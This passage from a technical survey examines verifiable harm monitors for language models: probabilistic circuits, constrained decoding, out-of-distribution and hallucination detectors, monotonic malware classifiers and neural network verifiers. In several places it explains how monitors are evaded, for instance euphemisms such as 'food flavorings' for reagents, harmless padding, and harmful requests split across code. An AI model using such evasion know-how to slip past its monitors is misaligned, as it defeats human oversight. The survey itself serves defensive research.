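Anyone can list all the cases for two features, but with hundreds of features the calculation is feasible only if the circuit's structure follows certain rules.

A circuit is *smooth* if all the children of each sum node cover the same variables. If the branch for ordinary mail left out the account's age, the values for the four possible messages would add up to 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9 instead of 1, because that branch would contribute its full weight once for new accounts and again for old ones. Setting the age input to 1 would then no longer give the right sum.

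A circuit is *decomposable* if the children of each product node share no variables. The sum of f(x)g(y) over x and y then equals the sum of f times the sum of g. If both children depended on x, this split would fail. For example, if f and g each gave probability ½ to each of x's two values, the sum of f(x)g(x) would be ½, while the product of the separate sums would be 1.

Vergari and colleagues explain that a circuit can sum over any set of variables in a single pass if and only if it is smooth and decomposable. These sums are called marginals. A conditional probability, such as the 0.47 above, is one marginal divided by another.

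Finding the most probable state is harder, because the state with the largest total probability may not have the largest single contribution. Suppose one part of a mixture contributes 0.4 to state A, and two other parts each contribute 0.3 to state B. State B is more probable, at 0.6, but a search for the largest single contribution would choose A. A circuit is *deterministic* if, for any complete input, at most one child of each sum node has a value above zero. Each sum then has at most one nonzero term, so a computer can replace every sum with a maximum. The spam circuit becomes deterministic if the class counts as a variable. Its most probable state is ordinary mail with no link, sent from an old account, at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648.

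Ordinary determinism does not make it easy to find the most probable values of a few variables while averaging over the rest. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter condition, marginal determinism, which requires that the chosen variables alone distinguish the children of a sum node.

*Structured decomposability* requires any two product nodes that cover the same variables to split them in the same way. Two circuits that split their variables alike are compatible, and multiplying them gives a new circuit whose size is at most roughly the product of their sizes. This makes averages easy to compute. If a circuit p describes harmful inputs, and a compatible circuit f equals 1 for inputs the monitor flags and 0 for the rest, then Σ p(x)f(x) is the monitor's exact detection rate under p. Vergari and colleagues note that a sum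 of decision trees can be rearranged to match any decomposable circuit, so the average score of such an ensemble can also be computed exactly.

| Query | Structure that makes it easy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal or conditional probability | smooth and decomposable | proportional to circuit size |
| Most probable complete state | also deterministic | proportional to circuit size |
| Most probable values of some variables, averaging over the rest | also marginally deterministic | polynomial |
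| Product of two circuits, or the average of one under the other | compatible with each other | product of the two sizes |

The worst-case query on the spam filter can also be answered efficiently. The odds of spam are the prior odds, 1/9, multiplied by one ratio for each feature. A link multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8. A new account multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and an old one by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. To find the least suspicious message with a link, a computer picks the smaller ratio for each remaining feature, which takes one step per feature. For richer circuits, Vergari and colleagues proved that dividing one deterministic circuit by another compatible one gives another deterministic circuit. A computer can therefore find the extreme value of the odds without trying every input.

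Some queries described as robustness queries don't measure the worst case. In his lecture, Vergari asks whether one can certify that no adversarial examples exist, and translates this into computing the model's average output when random noise is added to the input. But an attacker chooses the disturbance, so the average can look safe even if one particular change would defeat the model.

### Exact about the circuit, not about the world

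Suppose the spammers learn about the hole and buy old accounts, so that 90 per cent of spam comes from old accounts and 10 per cent from new ones. The filter then catches only 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent of spam, and a message with a link from an old account is spam with probability 0.072/(0.072 + 0.072) = 0.5. The circuit still gives a detection rate of 72 per cent and a probability of 0.10, because it calculates both correctly from a distribution that no longer matches the mail.

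The main limit of the case for circuits, as Choi acknowledges, is that guarantees about fairness or robustness hold "with respect to the distribution of the world" in which a system operates, and modeling that distribution involves inherent uncertainty. Choi gives the example of checking loan decisions for gender bias, which requires knowing how applicants' features are distributed for each gender. Choi proposes modeling the uncertainty as well, for instance by treating the labels in the training data as biased versions of hidden fair ones. That helps with errors someone has thought to describe, but attackers can still change what they send after the developers have fitted the circuit.

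### Steering a language model with a circuit

Circuits already work alongside language models, though to steer what the models write and not to flag it. Suppose a text must satisfy some constraint α, such as containing a given phrase. A language model picks one token at a time, so it needs to know how each candidate token affects the chance of satisfying α later. Bayes' rule gives

p(next token | text so far, α) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(α | text so far, next token).

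*Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs* (Van den Broeck, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "It's a pain" and must stay non-toxic. The language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 as the next word and "to" a probability of 0.1. If the finished text has a 0.1 chance of being non-toxic after "in" and a 0.8 chance after "to", multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.03 for "in" and 0.08 for "to", so "to" becomes the more likely choice.

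The first factor comes from the language model. Computing the second would require summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. The steering methods therefore take it from a simpler model, a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves through a sequence of hidden states, where each state depends only on the one before and each token depends only on the current state. It can be written as sums and products, which makes it a probabilistic circuit. Researchers distil the HMM from the language model by sampling a large amount of the language model's text and training the HMM to imitate it. Van den Broeck calls the HMM a "tractable digital twin" and describes using it in place of the language model as "abusing Bayes rule".

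*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced GeLaTo, which did this for constraints that require certain keywords to appear. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which extended the approach to any constraint expressible as a finite automaton. The automaton reads tokens from left to right, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the text at the end. Three states are enough to check that the phrase "gets cold" appears.

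Ctrl-G works backwards from the end of the text. Let z be the HMM's state and s the automaton's state. At the last token, the probability of success is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. At each earlier position,

P(success | z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) p(token | z′) P(success | z′, s′),

where the sum runs over every next hidden state z′ and every token, and s′ is the automaton's state after reading that token.

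Consider a hidden Markov model (HMM) with a calm state, in which it never produces a banned word, and a heated state, in which half its words are banned. Before each word, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. If one word remains, the chance of avoiding a banned word is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 from the calm state and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 from the heated one. If two words remain, the chance is 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 0.88 from the calm state and about 0.34 from the heated one. Each extra word adds one more such step, although it multiplies the number of possible texts.

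Zhang and colleagues proved that generating n tokens this way takes time O(nmh²), where m is the number of connections in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states in the HMM. The calculation is fast because it multiplies two compatible circuits, the HMM and the automaton, which both process the text one token at a time from left to right. The largest factor is h². Ctrl-G's HMM has roughly 2 billion parameters and 32,768 hidden states, which allow about a billion transitions.

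The probability of meeting the constraint is exact for the HMM but only approximate for the language model. Even so, if a token makes the constraint impossible to satisfy, its second factor is zero and Ctrl-G never chooses it. A poor HMM can therefore make the text awkward, but it can't make the finished text violate the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G, used with a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 on story editing. Each system had to continue a story or fill a gap in one while including given phrases, keeping to a given length, or both. Human raters, who did not know the constraints, scored the writing from 1 to 5.

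| | GPT-4 | Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation: constraints met | 57% | 100% |
| Continuation: constraints met and quality above 3 | 56% | 92% |
| Continuation: average quality | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Filling a gap: constraints met | 36% | 100% |
| Filling a gap: constraints met and quality above 3 | 24% | 79% |
| Filling a gap: average quality | 3.44 | 3.67 |

Newer models follow instructions better than GPT-4, but there is still no guarantee that they will. In an example from Van den Broeck's talk, GPT-4.1 mini failed in April 2025 to use "frisbee", "caught" and "dog" in that order. On a standard test of writing sentences from given keywords, Ctrl-G included all the keywords every time, while earlier methods guided by neural classifiers managed 47 and 89 per cent. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) reuses the distilled HMM during reinforcement learning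 to guide a model's reasoning towards chosen patterns.

An automaton's weakness as a monitor is that it checks literal strings. It can guarantee that an answer never contains the name of a chemical reagent, but attackers can satisfy that constraint by having the model call reagents "food flavorings".

### Replacing literal rules with a learned score

TRACE, the system that Weng and colleagues built, tries to steer by meaning. A classifier takes the place of the automaton, and TRACE computes the expected probability that the finished text will have some attribute, such as being non-toxic. A neural classifier would make that sum intractable again, so TRACE uses one with a very simple form:

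p(non-toxic | text) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ).

Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The same backward calculation then works, multiplying in each token's weight as the token appears.

The results were good by the standards of small models. For each prompt from a test set designed to provoke toxic text, the researchers generated 25 continuations and scored them with Perspective API, a learned classifier. TRACE cut the chance that at least one of GPT-2 Large's continuations was toxic from 25 per cent to between 2 and 3 per cent, and to 1.6 per cent with an extra adjustment during generation. Direct preference optimisation, which retrains the model itself, also reached 2 to 3 per cent but made its output less varied. With Gemma 2B, TRACE cut the figure from 23 to 2 per cent. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as usual, and training a classifier for a new attribute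 took about ten seconds.

Weng and colleagues found that their classifier predicted toxicity less accurately than neural classifiers, as one would expect from a score that ignores context. TRACE still steered better than GeDi and FUDGE, two older methods that use neural guides to estimate where a text is heading. The researchers conclude that exact calculation with a simple classifier can match or beat rougher estimates with a complex one. The quality of the HMM also mattered, as one trained on 10 million samples of Gemma's text gave somewhat better results than one trained on 1 million.

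The probability that TRACE computes resembles the one that Constitutional Classifiers estimate after each token, though they learn theirs directly from examples. In principle, a developer could stop an answer when TRACE's probability crossed a threshold. But TRACE's classifier multiplies fixed word weights, so "venom" would have the same weight in a question about blood pressure drugs as in one about poisoning someone. Toxicity is an unusually favourable test for such a classifier because it often shows in individual words. Weapons questions that experts have disguised would be a much harder test.

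### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A probability model might also help a monitor by recognising inputs unlike anything in its training data. A low probability would be a warning that the monitor's other judgements are unreliable. Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, found that circuits were not good at this, although many researchers had assumed they would be.

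Researchers trained a probabilistic circuit to classify photographs of house numbers, then showed it photographs of other things. The circuit was often confident about these too. Its score for separating familiar from unfamiliar images by confidence, where higher is better, was about 30 on each of three unfamiliar sets.

Their repair adapts a technique from neural networks called dropout, which deletes connections at random. If the output changes a lot when different connections disappear, the model is uncertain. Neural networks need many runs to measure this variation, but a circuit allows a formula. Consider a sum node whose children have fixed, independent values Nᵢ and weights wᵢ. If each connection survives with probability q, the variance of the node's value is

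q(1 − q) Σ wᵢ²Nᵢ².

The method, called tractable dropout inference, carries means and variances from the inputs up to the root in one pass. It raised the scores on the three image sets to 65, 66 and 82. Dropout with 100 random runs did slightly better, at 69, 70 and 85.

The repair loses some of the exactness that motivated it. When nodes share inputs, their values vary together, and the researchers have to bound that effect, ignore it or rely on special structure. Turning the result into uncertainty about a class takes another approximation. The researchers also did not settle how to choose the dropout rate.

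Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) introduce a method that tests a whole batch of inputs at once, in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Most earlier methods use only the probability at the root, and unfamiliar inputs sometimes receive a higher probability there than familiar ones. The new method records the values of many nodes inside the circuit, averages them over the batch, and measures how far these averages are from those the circuit would produce. Developers can compute the expected averages and their variances exactly from products of circuits, so the test needs no extra sample of familiar data. The calculation is slow for large circuits, but they have to do it only once.

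The researchers trained each circuit on one class of records from a dataset and presented other classes as unfamiliar. They set the tests to raise false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar batches. The results, averaged over five datasets, were as follows.

| Records in batch | Unfamiliar batches detected, root only | Unfamiliar batches detected, many nodes | False alarms on real data, root only | False alarms on real data, many nodes |
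|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 28% | 72% | 5% | 7% |
| 100 | 54% | 99% | 7% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 100% | 45% | 18% |

On single records, the new test did no better than chance and the old one only slightly better, so neither would work as a monitor that judges one prompt at a time. A developer might still use the new test to detect a change in overall traffic. The dropout repair didn't help much in this setting. It detected 79 per cent of unfamiliar batches of 1,000, against 77 per cent for the plain root probability.

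The new test raises more false alarms when the circuit's distribution doesn't match the real data. When the researchers drew batches from the circuit itself, the test raised false alarms on about 6 per cent, close to the target. On real data from the familiar class, the rate rose with the size of the batch, because larger batches expose smaller errors in the fitted model. The problem was far worse for images of handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, false alarms rose from 18 per cent for images of 7 by 7 pixels to 82 per cent for images of 28 by 28. The circuit fitted the larger images less well, and the test correctly detected that real digits did not come from the circuit's distribution. The fit may be even worse for text, which is far more complicated than 784 black or white pixels.

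### Circuits as monitors of language models

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use a probabilistic circuit as a frontier model's harm monitor. Vergari, Choi and Van den Broeck make a general case for exact inference and apply it to problems such as missing data, fairness and controlled generation. Systems such as ShieldAgent and *PL-Guard* (2026) apply probabilistic rules to safety, but only after a neural network has determined which facts hold.

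*ProbGuard* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses a Markov chain instead of a circuit. It reduces an AI agent's situation to a small set of symbolic states and computes the probability that the agent will stay within a safety rule. In one example, an agent in a simulated home plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The computed probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the required 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The calculation's accuracy is limited by how well the states are chosen and how well the chances of moving between them are estimated.

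The closest thing to a circuit monitor for a language model is PCNET, which detects false statements rather than harmful ones. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) describes PCNET for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It uses a small neural network to compress the model's final activations at the latest token to 128 numbers, then passes these to a circuit. Training on pairs of true and false answers raises the circuit's score for true answers and lowers it for false ones. PCNET therefore treats a low score as a sign of hallucination, meaning a fluent but false answer.

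Given a random pair of one true and one false answer, PCNET ranked the false one as more suspicious 91 to 98 per cent of the time on three question-answering benchmarks, depending on the model and the benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the figure was 66 to 81 per cent, still ahead of the other detectors tested. About 100 labelled examples were enough for near-peak performance on one of the easier benchmarks.

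These results are strong, but PCNET's detector doesn't use the advantage of circuits, which lies in queries about whole sets or distributions of inputs. It computes the exact score of one activation vector at a time, and an ordinary neural classifier also computes its own score exactly. PCNET's score isn't quite a probability either, because the input nodes rescale their contributions by learned amounts and the total no longer has to add up to 1. The neural network and the circuit also learn together, so the results don't show how much of the detection comes from the circuit.

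When the circuit models activations instead of text, a query could establish that it flags every vector in some region of its 128-dimensional space, but not which prompts produce those vectors. As with proofs about the final layer of a neural monitor, the guarantee leaves out the networks that turn text into numbers. A circuit that modelled text directly would give exact answers about prompts, but it would have to fit language closely enough for those answers to matter. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) addresses this issue by comparing how much circuits and large language models can represent.

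## The case for trees and rules trained to be verifiable

Spam filters and malware detectors are a more direct precedent for verifiable monitors than probabilistic circuits are. They face attackers who adapt to them, and researchers have restricted some of them so they could prove how the detectors and filters behave under attack. Those researchers also measured how much the restrictions reduced detection.

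Most of these detectors use decision trees. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, such as whether a program imports more than ten library functions. Each answer leads either to another comparison or to a leaf, which gives the verdict. A tree ensemble combines many trees, for example by majority vote, and is usually more accurate than a single tree.

A single tree is easy to check. The comparisons on the way to a leaf set upper and lower limits on the features, so each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs. A computer can determine whether an attacker can change the verdict on an input by measuring how far the input is from each box with the wrong verdict. Ensembles are much harder to check, because the attacker has to change the verdicts of most of the trees at once, and the input changes needed for different trees may be incompatible. Checking an ensemble is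 NP-complete, as is checking the most popular kinds of neural network.

### Ensembles with widely spaced thresholds

In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) changed the models instead of looking for a better verifier. They call this approach verifiable learning and apply it to ensembles that vote.

Their example has three trees that compare the same feature with 10, 12 and 17. Suppose an input has the value 11 and the attacker can change it by at most k = 2, to anything from 9 to 13. Lowering it to 10 makes the first tree misclassify it, and raising it above 12 does the same to the second. No value does both, and the attacker can't reach the third threshold, so at least two trees always vote correctly. A verifier that examined the trees separately would find two of the three vulnerable and wrongly conclude that an attacker could change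 the majority vote.

The thresholds 12 and 17 cannot cause this confusion. They are 5 apart, which is more than 2k = 4, so the attacker can push any given input across at most one of them. In a large-spread ensemble, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. Changing a feature can then affect at most one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and an attacker can combine them without conflict.

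This lets a verifier check each tree separately and combine the results. It finds the smallest change that makes each tree err, sorts these changes by size, and tests whether the attacker can make enough of them within the limit k to make the majority vote wrong. Suppose three trees need changes of 1, 1.5 and 3, each to a different feature, and k is 2. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can make the first two changes and succeed. If it applies to the total change, the ensemble is safe, because those two changes add up to 2.5. For m trees with N nodes in total, the check takes O(N + m log m) time.

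Training is harder because many trees in an ordinary ensemble reuse the same important features and thresholds. On the datasets that Calzavara and colleagues used, any two trees from an ordinary ensemble broke the spacing rule. Their algorithm therefore picks trees with little overlap and pushes clashing thresholds apart by random amounts. The table gives results for ensembles of 101 trees against the largest input changes tested. "Robust" means that the ensemble classifies an input correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes.

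| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts or dresses | 96% | 92% | about 51% | 89% |
| Handwritten 2s or 6s | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

In most of the settings tested, accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points, but in these larger ensembles it fell most on the two security tasks. The error rate on malware rose from 2 to 12 per cent. An ordinary ensemble of only 25 trees did as well as the larger restricted one, so the restriction cancelled the whole benefit of the extra trees. On web spam, accuracy fell by 9 points while robustness rose by 1 point.

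The large-spread ensemble was much faster to verify. The researchers' program checked it on the whole test set of handwritten digits in 129 seconds. SILVA, a verifier for ordinary ensembles, took 14,448 seconds on one of the same size and gave no answer for 190 of about 4,200 images.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to boosting, in which each tree contributes a score and later trees correct the errors of earlier ones. If the attacker's limit applies to each feature separately, the verifier can pick the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree, which takes time proportional to the size of the ensemble. If the limit applies to the total change, or to the number of features changed, the problem is NP-hard again even with widely spaced thresholds. The attacker then has to choose between changes that use little of the limit but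 shift the score only a little and changes that use more of it but shift the score a lot, as in the knapsack problem. In the paper's tests, a standard technique for knapsack problems still solved the cases within seconds.

Boosting also removed most of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy did not fall when the limit applied to each feature, and otherwise fell by at most 3 points. The largest drop was on web spam, from 99 to 96 per cent, which quadrupled the error rate. Exact verification also showed that the web spam ensemble was robust on only 79 per cent of inputs against an attacker who could change any three of the 254 features.

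*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025), a learning theory paper on simple geometric classifiers, describes a similar trade. Its algorithm produces a classifier with "reduced expressivity", which makes the classifier's robustness checkable. Under standard kinds of complexity assumptions, a customer could have an untrusted company train the classifier and then verify the result.

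Large-spread ensembles lose some accuracy, but a more serious limitation is that they cover only attacks that make small changes. In the 2023 experiments on web spam, attackers could change each feature by at most 0.0006, because models of that data would be too fragile to use against larger changes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) explains why small changes are the wrong assumption for malware. An altered picture has to look the same to people, but a malicious program only has to keep working, so its author can change as much of it as they like.

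### Rules proved for every input

The proofs for large-spread ensembles are also local. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) sought global proofs, which hold even for inputs that attackers invent after training.

The classifiers consist of rules that add to or subtract from a score. One classifier detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, and it flags a site if the score is 0 or more. One of its rules subtracts 1.99 if the site does not use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and runs at most one background task.

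Chen and colleagues defined five properties for such classifiers. The simplest is monotonicity, which requires that F(x) ≤ F(x′) whenever inputs x and x′ differ only in that feature j is larger in x′, where F is the classifier's score. A developer can also require that the score never rise as a feature increases. The table describes all five properties as they apply to spam accounts on Twitter.

| Property | What the proof guarantees |
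|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Increasing a chosen feature never lowers the score, or never raises it |
| Stability | Changing one cheap feature by any amount moves the score by no more than a set limit |
| High confidence | Changing one cheap feature cannot clear an account that the classifier rates at least 98% likely to be spam |
| Redundancy | Clearing such an account requires changes to cheap features from at least two groups |
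| Small neighbourhood | Slight changes to all the features together move the score only slightly |

To decide which features are cheap for spammers to change, Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost about $1,600 on average, compared with $300 for accounts with longer names, and prices rose with the number of followers. They therefore required that extra followers never raise an account's spam score, so that a spammer who wanted to look popular would have to pay for them. They treated the number of tweets and the share of tweets containing links as cheap to change.

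Each time training produces a new set of rules, a verifier turns the rules and a violation of the property into a system of equations and inequalities whose unknowns are 0 or 1. Any solution is a counterexample, so if there is none, the property holds for every input. In the mining example, the verifier finds that a site with one background task scores higher than an otherwise identical site with three. Training then adds the constraint that the first score must not exceed the second, and adjusts the rules to fit the data as well as possible under all the constraints so far. This repeats until the verifier finds no violation or the constraints contradict each other.

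This check, unlike the one for large-spread ensembles, isn't guaranteed to finish quickly, so the method depends on small models. The Twitter classifier with all five properties came from six trees with at most five comparisons on any path, which gives at most 192 rules. The Twitter account models took a median of 29 hours to train, compared with about a minute for an ordinary classifier.

The ordinary classifier caught 87.0 per cent of spam accounts on Twitter and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of other accounts. With all five properties proved, the classifier caught 81.6 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent, so the share of spam accounts missed rose by about two-fifths, from 13.0 to 18.4 per cent. On mining websites, a classifier with four properties proved still caught every malicious site in the test, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3 to 3.2 per cent. For a monitor whose traffic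 is almost all harmless, that increase would be worse than the Twitter result.

Using cheap features under a guarantee worked better than discarding them. A model without the cheap features caught 79.9 per cent of spam links, while one that used them with the high-confidence property caught 97.6 per cent. However, the second model had a false positive rate of 5.4 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for an ordinary classifier.

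The guarantees also don't cover some easy attacks. A spammer who changes both the number of tweets and the share that contain links alters two groups of features, so neither the high-confidence property nor the redundancy property applies.

### Malware detectors that padding cannot fool

Attackers often hide a malicious program by adding harmless-looking code to it. A monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature increases, can block this completely if it uses only features that attackers can easily increase but not decrease. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, selected such features from an existing detector. They kept imported library functions, for example, because an attacker can easily import one the program doesn't need, but removing one it does need may break the program. They dropped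 features that attackers could change freely, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

Incer and colleagues trained and tested boosted trees with monotonic constraints on more than a million programs. The detector caught 62 per cent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Its detection rate was about 13 per cent below that of an unrestricted classifier, a loss they call the cost of security. Microsoft credits them with proposing the technique and points out that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade such a model.

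Gimenez and colleagues proved that every detector that resists a given set of transformations is equivalent to a monotonic detector on suitably processed features. This is weaker support for monotonicity than it sounds. A robust detector's own output would qualify as such a feature, so the theorem does not help anyone find the features needed to build one.

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are difficult for attackers to reduce and measured how often a detector scored a random malicious program above a random harmless one. Boosted trees did so 92.3 per cent of the time without monotonic constraints and 76.2 per cent with them. An unconstrained random forest, which is an ensemble of separately trained trees, scored 94.6 per cent and resisted all the test attacks on 98.5 per cent of malware samples. The researchers considered the forest the best compromise. The constrained trees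 resisted every attack, and their guarantee also covers untested attacks, but they were much worse at distinguishing malware from harmless programs. With a standard set of several thousand features, constrained trees resisted the attacks on only 73.5 per cent of samples, because attackers could lower some of those features.

The tradeoff looks different once attackers respond. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year, updated it monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and let attackers add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the last column, attackers disguise all the malware and the detectors are retrained on disguised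 examples.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that attackers could disguise | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% | 7.5 |
| LSE-Forest | 24.2 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |
| Neural set model | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 |
| MalSets, its monotonic version | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

LSE-Forest appears to be the 2023 large-spread ensemble. If so, its proofs were still valid but did not apply here, because they cover small changes and the attackers made large ones. Monotonic boosted trees lost 37 per cent of their F1 score when not under attack, but did far better than ordinary trees under attack.

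MalSets, the system that Herzog and colleagues designed, reduces the loss by using a neural network to read the features. Each feature is a string of text, such as the name of a permission. A text encoder and a small network turn each string into 200 numbers, and MalSets keeps the largest value at each of the 200 positions. Suppose a malicious string has the value 0.9 at one position. Adding a harmless string with the value 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.9, whereas a detector that sums its evidence might let harmless strings cancel it. The final score is a weighted sum of the maxima with no negative weights. If S is the app's set of strings and o is whatever the attacker adds, then

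f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S).

This guarantee comes from the way MalSets combines the strings, so it holds whatever the encoder has learned. Nobody has to verify the encoder, which interprets the strings, and its designers can make it as expressive as they like.

### From features to text and agent logs

A monitor for language models could borrow this design. It might score each sentence of a prompt separately and keep the highest scores, so that harmless padding could not hide a sentence it had judged dangerous. But it would miss requests that become harmful only when the sentences are read together, such as a forbidden question split across the functions of a program. If it scored longer passages to catch these, an attacker's padding could change the passages being scored, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

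Attackers can also replace words instead of adding them. Herzog and colleagues' guarantee does not cover attacks that remove or disguise malicious features. Malware detectors have some protection because removing an import can break a malicious program, but a language model can still follow a request once the conversation has established that "food flavorings" means reagents. Chen and colleagues had 15 features for Twitter accounts, each with a clear meaning, and could look up what some of them cost to change. Free text has no comparable list. If each word is a feature, almost every feature is easy to change, and nobody knows how hard it is for an attacker to change one coordinate of a neural representation.

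Monotonicity also prevents a monitor from lowering its score when the context makes a passage look harmless. For example, a passage about snake venom is less worrying when the rest of the text concerns blood pressure, but a monotonic monitor could not take that into account. This may be an advantage where the context is easy to fake. The designers of Claude Code's monitor withhold the agent's explanations from it for a similar reason.

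Agent logs resemble the logs used to detect malware because both record actions. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonic neural networks to the logs of running programs, so that each new line can raise but never lower the estimated probability that a program is malicious. A similar monitor for agents could raise its score when an agent reads a password file and contacts an unfamiliar server, and later harmless activity would not lower it. But a score raised by mistake would also stay raised, which could be a serious problem in sessions that last for hours.

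An agent can also carry out the same action in different ways, such as by writing a script to delete files instead of using the usual command. Recording deletions in the operating system would catch both, and would give developers a short list of meaningful features like those used in malware detection. However, the same deletion may be sabotage or what the user requested, and a record of file operations doesn't show which.

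## The case for verifying neural networks as they are

A computer can check trees, rules and monotonic models, but they miss some harm that a neural network would detect. Researchers who verify neural networks hope to avoid that loss by keeping the trained network and improving the program that checks it. With a good enough verifier, a developer could use whichever monitor catches the most harm and still prove, for example, that no small change to the representation of a flagged prompt would make the monitor clear it.

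Neural network verifiers have improved a great deal. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked its safety properties in 2017, each check took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs have now settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check, though faster hardware must account for part of the gain.

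### Solvers, bounds and branch-and-bound

Most networks in this field use ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the sign of each unit's input is fixed, the network becomes a single linear function, and finding its lowest value is easy. The difficulty is the number of possible sign combinations, which is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for fifty units of unknown sign.

*Exact solvers* hand this search to a general-purpose program for logic or optimisation. An integer program gives each unit a switch a, which is 0 or 1. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and r is the unit's output, the constraints are

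r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and a = 0 forces r = 0. The verifier then adds the statement that the property fails and searches for a solution, as Chen and colleagues' verifier does for rules. Solvers based on satisfiability express the same search as logical constraints. Some record which combinations of signs led to a contradiction and never try them again.

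*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) traces the proof that this problem is NP-complete to the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early solver. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. For example, for the clause "a or b or not c", ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can have one such unit for each clause, plus extra units that detect inputs other than 0 and 1.

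*Bound propagation* gives up exactness for speed. The simplest version carries an interval for each unit from layer to layer. Consider a network with

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y ≥ 0 − 1 = −1. But y can never be −1. That would require the first term to be 0, which happens only if both inputs are 0, and the second to be 1, which happens only if x₁ is 1. Intervals lose track of the fact that both terms depend on the same inputs.

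CROWN, a widely used method, keeps track of this by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. If z can have either sign, ReLU(z) lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above any line λz with λ between 0 and 1. CROWN combines these lines into a linear bound on the output in terms of the original inputs. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU changes nothing. The second has l = −1 and u = 1, so it is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. This gives

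y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2,

which is lowest at (0, 0), where it equals −½. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes λ to tighten the result. It doesn't help here, because the loose line is the upper one, which has no adjustable slope.

*Branch-and-bound* joins the two approaches by splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ solves the example:

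- if x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂,
- if x₁ ≤ x₂, then y = x₁ + x₂.

Neither expression can be negative and both can reach 0, so the exact minimum is 0. In the worst case, the number of parts still doubles with each unit whose sign is unknown. In practice, good bounds settle most parts early, and a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of parts at once.

### What verifiers can settle in 2026

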